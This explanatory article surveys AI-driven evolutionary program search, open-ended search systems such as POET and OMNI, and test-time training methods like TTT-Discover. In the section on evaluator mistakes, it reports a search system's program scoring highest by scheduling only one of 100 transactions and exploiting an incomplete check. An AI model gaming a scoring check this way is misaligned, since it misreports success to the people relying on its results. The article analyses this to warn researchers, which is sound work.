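The answer may also change with the language model, because stronger models may need less help from either kind of search. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 models. On most of the problems it worked on in October 2026, OpenAI's unreleased model received a single prompt.

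### A better formulation beat a better search

The most striking result in the paper by Gideoni and colleagues concerns the uncertainty inequality. This inequality applies to functions that are negative at zero and whose Fourier transforms, which describe them as combinations of waves, are also negative at zero. For each function, A is the distance from zero beyond which it is never negative, and B is the same distance for its transform. A and B can't both be very small, and the problem is to find the largest constant C such that A × B ≥ C for all these functions. The product A × B for any one of them is an upper limit on C, so mathematicians look for functions with a small product.

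AlphaEvolve searched functions of a form that mathematicians had proposed in 2017, which has only three coefficients to choose. It adjusted the coefficients and lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 with a function very similar to the old one. ShinkaEvolve and both kinds of sampling also reached 0.3521, which suggests that functions of this form can't lower the bound much further.

Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a wider range of functions and make the search easier. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. This improved on AlphaEvolve's bound by about twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the earlier one, and the gain came from people who understood the mathematics rewriting the problem. One example can't show how often this happens, but it makes it hard to credit a new bound to the search alone.

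Small hints can have a similar effect. When the prompt included a function that calculates the largest possible radii for given centres, random sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's score of 2.63598 on circle packing after 1,000 programs. Hints can also do harm. ShinkaEvolve reached that score in all three runs that started from a fixed arrangement of tiny circles, but in only one of three that started from a more sophisticated program, which arranged the circles in rings.

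### What changes during a run

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four systems on mathematical and programming problems. Each run had 100 iterations. In a typical mathematical run, the best program was only six edits from the starting program, so most of the search had gone into branches that did not lead to it. About 30% of the lines that the language models added were identical to ones they had deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before.

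Many of the edits only changed numbers, such as a step size or the number of repetitions. To test how much these edits mattered, the researchers took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numbers with a standard optimization method, using 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the whole run. The evolutionary search was therefore useful for finding a good kind of program, but an ordinary optimizer could have done much of the later work. Edits that changed a program's structure or added an outside software library were more likely to raise the score, but they were rarer.

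Luck also affects comparisons between systems. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and a third system, AdaEvolve, 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. All three used the same language model. One task, Cloudcast, is to plan cheap transfers of data to many places:

| System | Average single run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |
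| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |

The scores are in thousandths, and higher is better. EvoX is usually the worst choice for a single run and the best for forty. Most papers report one to three runs, so their top-scoring method could easily differ from that of a larger study.

The best way to divide a budget among runs also varied. With a budget of about 800 programs on a scheduling task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. This also limits what can be concluded from the comparison by Gideoni and colleagues, because a single long ShinkaEvolve run may not have been the best use of $20.

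### Mistakes in the evaluator

The highest score in the study by Oved and colleagues came from a program that did almost none of its task. The task was to put 100 database transactions in an order that finishes them as quickly as possible, for each of three workloads. The score was

1,000,000 ÷ (1 + total completion time)

The evaluator checked that a schedule didn't list any transaction twice, but not that it listed all of them. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. Its completion time of 46 gave it a score of 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 of the 300 transactions and scored 4,973. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 and had the lowest score, 4,386.

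This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that doesn't achieve what the score was meant to measure. The exploit appeared in two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs. AdaEvolve had the highest average score per run, 4,766, against 4,255 for EvoX. If both runs with the exploit scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, so AdaEvolve's lead came entirely from the exploit. A researcher who did only three runs would have had roughly a 15% chance of seeing the exploit.

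Checking that every transaction appears would fix this particular mistake. The general problem is harder to fix because an evolutionary search tries thousands of programs and builds on those that score well, including any that benefit from a mistake nobody has noticed. The more programs it tries, the more likely it is that one will benefit from such a mistake.

A score can also mislead when it contains no error. Pelleriti and colleagues retested programs for programming contests on the contests' private tests, which the search had not used. On one problem, OpenEvolve's changes raised the contest rating by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's lowered it by 1,610 even though they had raised the score on the public tests.

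A search can also select a program partly because it scored well by chance. Lange and colleagues also used ShinkaEvolve to design procedures for solving AIME competition problems with a language model, such as having several copies answer a question and review each other's work. Gideoni and colleagues found that procedures chosen by automated searches for their scores on the 2024 problems scored more than 10 percentage points lower on the 2025 problems. Simple majority voting dropped only about 5 points and did better on the 2025 problems. ShinkaEvolve had judged each procedure on three attempts at 30 problems, so the highest score was partly due to luck. Testing promising procedures again on more problems reduced this effect.

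### What people still supply

A successful run can depend on many human choices. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, the problem is to fit as many ones as possible into a table of zeros and ones, without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine intersections. OpenEvolve found tables that settled the exact answer for three sizes, including 116 ones for 11 rows and 21 columns, because earlier mathematical work had already shown that no table of those sizes could have more ones. The search cost between $15 and $30 per size.

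The researchers used tables because language models have trouble with the equivalent problem about networks. They doubled a table's score if it matched the best so far and quadrupled it if it set a new record. Each program also produced a second table, which could still earn some credit if it broke the rule only rarely. They discouraged the model from relying on random search and switched to stronger models later in the run. Even so, the method reproduced only four of the seven known answers it was tested against, so better tables may exist even where it found none.

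*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes them working for many months to find the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. They often learned what to ask for only after seeing what the system produced. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that a good formulation, or telling the system about a relevant theorem, could determine whether it improved a bound or got stuck.

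People usually choose the problem, decide what form a solution can take and write the scoring function. The method works only on problems where candidates can be scored automatically. Gideoni and colleagues note that a program could in principle invent a better formulation and check that it is equivalent to the original, but they know of no system that has done so. They suggest building systems that can change the problem they are working on.

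## Searching without a fixed goal

Long before language models could write code, researchers were trying to build systems that change their own problems. Much of this work is on open-ended search, in which a system has no fixed goal and should keep producing things that are new and learnable. Many of these researchers think, like Clune, that rewarding progress towards a fixed goal can be an obstacle.

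Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare searching with a fixed goal to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To escape, you first have to push your fingers together, but a search scored on how far apart they are would reject that step. They call such intermediate results stepping stones. On an ambitious problem, nobody knows the stepping stones in advance, so nobody can write a score that rewards them. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out in *ExpEvolve* (2026) that a fixed score can also hide which ideas matter once an evolutionary program search has filled up with variations on its best programs.

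### A maze with misleading dead ends

Lehman and Stanley tested an alternative called novelty search on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steers each robot, using sensors that detect the distance to the walls and the direction of the goal, and an evolutionary algorithm varies the networks. In the ordinary version of the algorithm, a robot scores higher the closer it is to the goal when its time runs out. But some dead ends lead close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one can outscore a robot partway along the correct route.

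Novelty search ignores the distance to the goal. It gives each robot the score

novelty = average distance to the k nearest neighbours

The distance here is the squared distance between two robots' final positions. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots whose final positions were new at the time. If k is 2, a robot that stops 3 and 5 units from its nearest neighbours scores (9 + 25)/2 = 17, while one in a crowded dead end, 1 unit from both neighbours, scores 1. Once many robots have visited a dead end, going there again scores low, so the search moves on. A separate check stops the run when a robot reaches the goal.

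| Maze | Novelty search | Distance to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, a third as many as a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, that goal-based search worked no better than choosing robots at random.

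The last row shows the limit of the method. With two walls gone, a robot could wander into the empty space outside, where every new stopping place counted as novel but taught it nothing about the maze. The walls had kept the number of possible behaviours small. In any large space of behaviours, a search for novelty alone can go on finding trivial variations forever.

People also have to decide which differences count. When Lehman and Stanley compared robots by their final distance from the goal instead of their position, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Two robots at equal distances on opposite sides of the goal then counted as identical, so the search could discard one as a repeat even if it would have helped lead to a solution.

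### POET

In novelty search the maze never changes, so the search eventually runs out of things to do there. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a system that invents obstacle courses while it learns to cross them. It keeps a population of pairs, each consisting of a terrain and a simulated two-legged walker. The first pair is flat ground and an untrained walker. POET then repeats four steps:

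1. It makes altered copies of terrains whose walkers already score at least 200, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps a little.
2. It tries a walker on each new terrain and keeps the terrain only if the score is between 50 and 300, so that it is neither too hard nor too easy. It gives priority to terrains unlike earlier ones, and when the population is full, the oldest pairs drop out.
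3. It trains every walker on its own terrain. The training method tests 512 slightly different versions of the walker's network and shifts the weights towards those that score well.
4. It regularly tries the walkers from other terrains on each terrain, and replaces the current walker if another does better.

The second step has the same purpose as the proposer rewards for intermediate difficulty in Absolute Zero and R-Zero. The fourth step allows a skill learned on one terrain to help on another. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to move in a crouch. A copy started training on a terrain with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this upright walker back to the flat ground, where it scored 349 after further training. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of extra training.

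Wang and colleagues tested whether the changing terrains were necessary by training new walkers directly on difficult terrains that POET had solved, using the same training method. To succeed, a walker had to reach the end and score at least 230. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on a terrain with wide gaps, 39.6 on very rough ground and 13.6 on a terrain with high stumps. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to go forward and stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle.

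A gradual approach did better, but not on the hardest terrains. It started on flat ground and made the obstacles larger step by step until they matched the target. It often solved targets in the easiest of three difficulty classes but fell well short in the other two. With transfer between terrains turned off, POET solved no terrains in the hardest class.

These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because every target was a terrain that POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a problem chosen in advance. The gradual method also had only as many training steps as POET had used on the target and its ancestors, which leaves out POET's work on unrelated branches. The results are good evidence that stepping stones help, but they don't show that POET needs the least computation to solve a particular terrain.

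### When the environments run out

POET's original terrains had only a few kinds of obstacle, and it measured how new a terrain was by hand-picked features such as stump height. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced both. A small neural network now sets the height of the ground at each point. Mutations can add parts to this network, so the terrain can become more and more intricate.

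Enhanced POET compares terrains by how the walkers rank on them, rather than by hand-picked features. Suppose walkers A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground, which gives them rank values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If high stumps reverse the order, the distance between the two terrains is √(1² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. A terrain that looks different but leaves the order unchanged has a distance of 0 from flat ground. The method could work in almost any domain, but on the original terrains it needed 82% more computation than the hand-picked features to reach the same variety and difficulty. A stricter test for transferring walkers between terrains reduced computation by about a fifth.

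The researchers also devised a measure, ANNECS, to track whether a run was still producing anything new. It counts the new environments that are neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers produced so far and that the system eventually solves. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations because the system had used up most of the possible obstacle courses. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising after 60,000 iterations, though somewhat more slowly in the second half of the run.

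Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder terrains, which take longer to solve. They still expect the count to stop rising eventually, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only so many kinds of ground. A better search algorithm can't remove this limit. The system would need a richer world, which would also contain far more trivial tasks.

### Language models as judges of interest

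An agent can spend unlimited time on tasks that are learnable but not worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging cutlery in slightly different ways. Researchers have proposed many formulas for what makes a task interesting, but a system that optimizes such a formula tends to find ways to score well without finding interesting tasks. Zhang and colleagues instead used a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, reasoning that it had been trained on a great deal of what people write about things they find interesting or boring.

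The OMNI experiments used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The tasks included 15 chosen as interesting, 90 repetitive versions of them, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. One method picked the agent's training tasks at random. Another used learning progress, favouring tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing. OMNI also used learning progress, but divided a task's chance of selection by 1,000 if GPT-3 classified it as boring.

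| How the method chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| Learning progress and GPT-3's judgement (OMNI) | 14 | 82 |

The figures are medians over ten runs, and a task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. OMNI also learned the most tasks overall, even though it rarely practised the repetitive ones. But the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were interesting, and their prompt included examples of such choices. The experiment shows a language model can recognize an obvious repeat, which is much easier than recognizing a promising new idea.

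*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the environments as well. One model reads descriptions of similar tasks from an archive, including tasks that agents failed, and proposes a new one. Another turns the description into Python code for the simulated world, the reward and a test of success. A further model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. An agent then trains on the task, starting from the network that solved the most similar earlier one. If the agent fails, the system can revise the code, for example to make the task easier.

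In one of the five short runs with training, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1. After agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, which an agent also learned to cross. The automatic test of success was less reliable than a proof checker. In a study, 50 people judged whether an agent had completed its task, and their verdicts agreed with the test 72.7% of the time.

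Faldor and colleagues measured progress with a version of ANNECS that counts a task only if a language model judges it interesting. By this measure, OMNI-EPIC kept making progress for as long as their budget allowed, and it did better than a version without the language-model judge. This result is partly circular, because a similar judgement both selects the tasks and measures the result. OMNI-EPIC also did better on a separate measure of how widely the task descriptions and code varied. However, that measure came from runs that trained no agent and treated every task as solvable.

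Python can in principle express any environment that a computer can simulate, so this approach could offer a much larger space of environments than the one that limited POET. In the experiments, though, all the code ran in a single physics simulator. Faldor and colleagues found no copies of their environments online, but couldn't rule out that the models were reproducing something similar from their training data.

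More recent work focuses on the order in which an agent meets new environments. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, argue that earlier systems often discovered isolated behaviours instead of a sustained progression. In their method, language models write variations of Craftax, a complex game that takes many steps to master. These variations serve as intermediate worlds between what the agent can do and what it can't do yet.

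### A definition that depends on the observer

It is hard to say whether any of these systems is truly open-ended without a definition. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, base theirs on an observer who watches a system's outputs and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs are both:

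- novel: for every t and every later output T, there is an even later output T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)
- learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

Suppose somebody is watching POET's terrains and makes these errors:

| Terrains seen so far | Error on terrain 20 | Error on terrain 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 |

The errors grow from left to right because later terrains are harder to predict (novelty), and shrink from top to bottom because seeing more terrains improves the predictions (learnability). Hughes and colleagues count POET as open-ended because it shows both properties. Mutations keep producing unfamiliar terrain, but each change is small, so a terrain's ancestors are a good guide to its features.

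A television that shows only static fails the test. The observer soon learns that every dot is random, and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other. If somebody keeps switching to random, unrelated channels, the pictures stay novel but aren't learnable, because the earlier ones don't help to predict the next.

No finite run can prove that a system will stay novel forever, so Hughes and colleagues also count systems that are open-ended for a limited time. POET is open-ended until it runs out of terrains. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, began to level off after about a month of training.

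Hughes and colleagues also argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because such an observer would need abilities far beyond any person's. They also accept that a model could in principle keep combining the ideas in its prompt in new ways if something outside the model checks the results.

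*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) argues that the field still has no rigorous definition of open-ended learning. It proposes that an agent must be able to keep acquiring enough useful information about its environment to keep improving its performance. Prediction alone would then not be enough, since an observer might learn to predict useless outputs.

### The problem of human taste

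The definition by Hughes and colleagues has no separate condition for interest, because the observer decides what is interesting by choosing which errors to count. For example, an observer of the walkers might care about how they cross a gap and ignore the exact angle of each knee. In OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, a language model makes a similar choice, using a notion of interest learned from human writing.

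Using a judge with human taste is hard to reconcile with the case for stepping stones, because the judge may reject important ones that look unpromising. Silver and Sutton see the same limit in human ratings. The judge's taste then becomes another fixed score, though a much broader one than distance to a goal. Faldor and colleagues suggest that the judge might generalize well beyond human data as it reads a growing archive of discoveries, but they leave this for future research.

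Removing human taste also creates problems. Hughes and colleagues warn that a search through all of mathematics could end up pursuing obscure theorems. They also point out that if people can no longer follow a system's outputs, it is no longer open-ended for them and they can't supervise it properly.

It isn't clear how well models reproduce human taste. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) observes that exploring agents either define what is interesting relative to themselves or take the definition from a language model, and that neither definition is compared with what people select. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) approaches the question by trying to replicate Picbreeder with models that can interpret images. Picbreeder was a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones to breed.

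Even if a model shared people's taste, that taste might not lead to discoveries. Researchers could test whether it does by training a model only on mathematics published before a certain year, asking it which neglected results of the time deserved more work, and checking how many of its choices later proved important. The test would give the model no credit for choosing a promising result that mathematicians still neglect.

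## Training a model on its own search for one problem

Unlike open-ended search, which keeps changing the problem, test-time training works on one fixed problem and updates the model's weights during the search. AlphaEvolve also works on one problem at a time, but it never updates its language model, so the model learns nothing from earlier prompts in the run. This may be one reason why such runs so often add back lines they have already deleted. Training the model on its own attempts might help it propose better ones.

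### How TTT-Discover works

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) introduced TTT-Discover, the best-known method of this kind, in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. They point out that a search for a discovery needs only one excellent solution, however bad the other attempts are, and that the model never has to work on any other problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead tries to raise the average reward, because people will use the trained model repeatedly.

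The system keeps an archive of up to 1,000 solutions. Each training step works like this:

1. The system chooses eight solutions from the archive as starting points.
2. The model makes 64 attempts from each one, writing out its reasoning and then a program.
3. An evaluator runs the programs and scores the results.
4. A single update changes the model's weights, using all 512 attempts.
5. The two best results from each starting point enter the archive.

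To choose starting points, the system gives each solution in the archive the priority

Q + c × R × P × √(1 + T) ÷ (1 + n)

n is the number of times the system has started from this solution or its descendants, and T is the number of starts from all solutions. P is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive, R is the gap between the best and worst rewards in the archive, and c is a constant, set to 1. AlphaGo Zero's tree search uses a very similar formula. In both, the second part favours options that look promising but have had few tries. Because n includes descendants, a family of similar solutions loses priority as the search explores it.

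TTT-Discover differs from AlphaGo Zero mainly in how it defines Q. In AlphaGo Zero, Q is the average value of the positions that a move led to, since a player can't take back a move that turns out badly. In TTT-Discover, Q is the highest reward that any attempt from a given starting solution has reached. Suppose four attempts from solution A all score 1.0, while four from solution B score 0, 0, 0 and 1.2. B's average is only 0.3, but it has produced the better solution, and the three failures wasted only computing time.

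### Rewarding the best attempt

The training objective applies the same idea to the weights. For attempts from one starting point, it is

J = log(average of e^(β × reward))

where β sets how strongly the objective favours high rewards. When β is close to 0, maximizing J amounts to maximizing the average reward, and when β is very large, only the best attempt matters. In the update, each attempt has the weight

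weight = e^(β × reward) ÷ average of e^(β × reward)

Suppose four attempts earn 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. With β = 1, the best attempt has a weight of 1.16 and each of the others 0.95, so the update treats them almost equally. With β = 10, the weights are 2.84 and 0.39. The system then subtracts 1 from each weight to get the advantage, so the update makes the best attempt more likely and the others less likely.

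The group-relative update would treat these four attempts in much the same way, because it divides by the standard deviation. The two methods differ more when some attempts fail completely:

| Reward | Group-relative advantage | TTT-Discover's advantage, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.71 | −1.00 |
| 1.0 | +0.43 | −0.57 |
| 1.0 | +0.43 | −0.57 |
| 1.2 | +0.85 | +2.15 |

The group-relative update mostly teaches the model to avoid failing. It reinforces the two ordinary attempts as well as the best one, whereas TTT-Discover reinforces only the best attempt.

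No single value of β works throughout a run. Early on, a large β lets a few lucky attempts dominate the update. Later, when improvements are tiny, a small β gives almost every attempt the same weight. For each starting point, the system therefore raises β until the weights have a KL divergence of one bit from equal weights, the same as if it ignored half the attempts and weighted the rest equally. In the first example, β would settle at about 12.8. If the best reward were 1.02 instead of 1.2, β would rise to about 128 and produce the same weights, so a small improvement late in the run can still teach the model as much as a large one did earlier.

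### Results

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights, and trained a small set of additional weights rather than the whole model. Each run made 25,600 attempts, in 50 steps of 512, and cost around $500 per problem. For comparison, they took the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model. On some problems they also ran OpenEvolve with the same model and number of attempts.

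| Problem | Better if | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Best of 25,600 | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
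| TriMul on an H100 chip, microseconds | Lower | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |
| AtCoder contest 39 | Higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | – | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from cell data | Higher | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

TriMul is a calculation used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The task is to write code that runs it as fast as possible on a graphics chip. TTT-Discover's code also took less than half as long as the best human entry on an older chip, the A100, although the reward was based only on speed on the H100. The competition's organizers said the code followed a strategy similar to the best human entries but carried it out better. They also warned that its use of less precise numbers, which the rules allowed, might cause instability in full-scale use.

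The method didn't set a record on every problem. It fell short of the record on the second autocorrelation inequality, matched the best known packing of 26 circles, and did not clearly beat the top human entry on a second chip-programming task. In the AtCoder contest, it won by only 65 points after starting from an AI-written program that would have come fifth.

OpenEvolve probably did worse than it should have, because its prompts grow very long and many of its attempts hit the model's length limit before finishing an answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point this out, and left the prompts unchanged to stay faithful to the original system. The comparison with independent sampling is therefore more informative. The minimum overlap problem asks how to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that no difference between their members comes up too often. On this problem, sampling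 alone improved on AlphaEvolve's bound by more than a third as much as TTT-Discover did. On TriMul, sampling fell far short of the human record.

### Which parts matter

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested variations of the method on TriMul, with the same number of attempts in each:

| Training | Starting points | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the best attempt, adaptive β | Priority formula | 1,203 |
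| Favours the best attempt, β fixed at 2 | Priority formula | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Priority formula | 1,986 |
| None | Priority formula | 2,061 |
| Favours the best attempt, adaptive β | Usually the best solution so far | 1,329 |
| Favours the best attempt, adaptive β | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | Always from scratch | 5,329 |
| None | Always from scratch | 5,352 |

The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, training achieved almost nothing, probably because the best code is the result of many small improvements, too many to make in one attempt. With the archive, ordinary training on the average reward cut the time by only 4%, while the full method cut it by 42%. So training the model was worthwhile on this task, but only with an objective suited to discovery. The evidence comes from one task, and better settings might have helped some of the weaker versions.

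### AlphaProof's variants

TTT-Discover needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve. A proof is either right or wrong, so a theorem that the model never proves gives it nothing to learn from. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof avoids this problem by training on easier or related theorems that it can sometimes prove.

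AlphaProof treats proving a statement in Lean as a single-player game. A network with three billion weights suggests the next step and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search uses both to look for a complete proof. In its main training, the system tried to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements, which a version of Gemini had translated from roughly a million problems in ordinary language. Mistranslations did little harm because the system could still try to prove or disprove a statement that didn't match the original problem.

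If the trained prover can't find a proof by search, Gemini writes variants of the theorem. It works from 791 example pairs that show how to simplify a problem, generalize it, propose a useful lemma or look for an analogy. For a claim about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only the even ones. Gemini then uses promising variants as examples for writing more, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the prover trains on the variants and the original theorem until it proves the original. Lean checks every proof. Like the frozen proposer in the SGS experiments, the variant writer doesn't learn from the solver's results, but here the supply of useful problems only has to last until one theorem is proved.

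| Computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

A TPU is one of Google's AI chips, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates. The last row used a thousand times as much computing as the second, and Hubert and colleagues report no search of that length without training. Search gained 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems when its computing increased 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours. If it kept gaining at the same rate for each tenfold increase in computing, it would reach about 56% with 500 TPU days, not far below the 58.3% that training achieved. Search may well level off long before that point, but the table alone can't show how much of the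 gain came from learning.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. People translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained for two to three days on variants of each problem it solved, far longer than contestants have. AlphaGeometry 2, another DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, which was the first AI result to reach medal standard. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem, and in the larger test it scored 20.3% in combinatorics, against 75.7% in number theory.

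### ThetaEvolve and EvoTune

Two other systems train the program-writing model during an evolutionary search. *ThetaEvolve* adds GRPO to a simplified OpenEvolve and uses a much smaller model, with eight billion weights. Since most changes to an already good program make it worse, the model could learn to return the program unchanged. The system therefore gives a negative reward for any program already in the archive. In tests with two models and four problems, runs with training did better than runs without it. One trained run lowered the bound in the first autocorrelation inequality to 1.50313, although it started from AlphaEvolve's solution.

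EvoTune (2025), like ThetaEvolve, combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that both systems rely too much on standard methods, which aren't designed to find one exceptional solution. When they ran TTT-Discover from scratch with a similar 8B model, it reached 1.50525 on the same inequality in fewer attempts than ThetaEvolve, which reached 1.50681 from scratch.

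### Written notes instead of new weights

A model can also learn from its attempts by taking notes. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues replaced the weight updates in TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve with a written memory and left the rest of each system unchanged.

Every two steps, the model reviews its recent attempts and updates two sets of notes. One contains up to 24 short practical guidelines, such as a warning that a Python function doesn't accept a certain setting. The other describes ideas that have raised a program's score, grouped by the principle behind them. Before working on a program, the model picks one of these ideas and writes an instruction for applying it to that program. Half of the attempts follow this instruction, and the other half use only the guidelines.

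These are the results with gpt-oss-120b in the TTT-Discover system:

| Problem | Better if | Neither | Weight updates | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |

Memory also did better than weight updates in all six comparisons with smaller models. With an 8B model, it used 83–85% less computation and took about half as long, excluding the time spent evaluating programs. These savings are calculated after counting the extra work of writing and reading the notes.

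The scores are less conclusive. Liu and colleagues took the results for weight updates from the original papers instead of rerunning the experiments, and the differences are small enough that some could be due to chance. In their own runs, the 8B model without memory or training reached 1.505242 on the first autocorrelation inequality, practically the same as the 1.50525 that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported with training. TTT-Discover may therefore have beaten ThetaEvolve on this inequality because of how it chooses starting points.

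All five problems in the study were mathematical constructions. Liu and colleagues didn't test TriMul, where training had made a large difference, so notes may still work well for some problems and weight updates for others. Using both didn't help. On the second autocorrelation inequality, the 8B model scored 0.9492 with notes alone, 0.9472 with training alone and 0.9441 with both, which was slightly worse than with neither. In the combined version, the model being trained also wrote the notes, which may have made the notes worse.

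The study at least shows that comparing a trained model with one that keeps no notes isn't a fair test of whether training is necessary.

### Training only an adviser

*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu et al., 2026) keeps the weight updates but applies them to a much smaller model. In its method, Guidance-TTT, a small adviser model reads a summary of an earlier solution and suggests in words how to change it. A stronger model, whose weights stay fixed, then writes the program. The program's score is used to train only the adviser. This takes less compute than training the stronger model, and the adviser can learn to choose good ideas without also having to learn to write code. But a good suggestion can still get a low reward if the stronger model implements it badly.

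The main test was a packing puzzle, scored by the percentage of space that irregular pieces fill across 70 cases. A trained 8B adviser working with GLM-5.2 as the stronger model scored 91.89, above the best human score of 89.10. With an untrained adviser, the score was 84.85. When the 8B model wrote the programs itself, with the same kind of training, it scored only 41.63.

Training the adviser mattered much less on TriMul, where it reduced the time from 1,257 to 1,226 microseconds. A larger adviser reduced it to 1,129, compared with 1,262 for TTT-Discover's code on the same equipment. Showing the adviser a second earlier solution lowered the packing score by almost ten points but improved the TriMul time to 1,167, which suggests caution about small differences.

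Much of Guidance-TTT's lead over TTT-Discover probably comes from GLM-5.2. TTT-Discover scored 83.72 on the packing puzzle with gpt-oss-120b, and Guidance-TTT scored 83.19 when it used the same model to write the programs. This Guidance-TTT run cost about $120, against $283 for TTT-Discover, but it made only 3,840 attempts instead of 25,600, so the saving comes partly from fewer attempts and not only from training a smaller model.

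### Discarding the weights

TTT-Discover keeps the best solution from a run and discards the trained model. Anyone can check the solution without the model, but whatever the model learned about finding such solutions is lost. The next problem therefore starts from the original weights and costs another $500, even if it closely resembles the last one.

Some evidence suggests that this wastes learning that could help with other problems. *ThetaEvolve* reports that models trained on one problem later improved faster and scored higher on others, even with no further training. Rewarding a model only for using the right output format didn't have this effect, so the models seem to have learned something about improving programs. AlphaProof can avoid part of the waste by training on the variants of several theorems at once, so what it learns from one may help with another.

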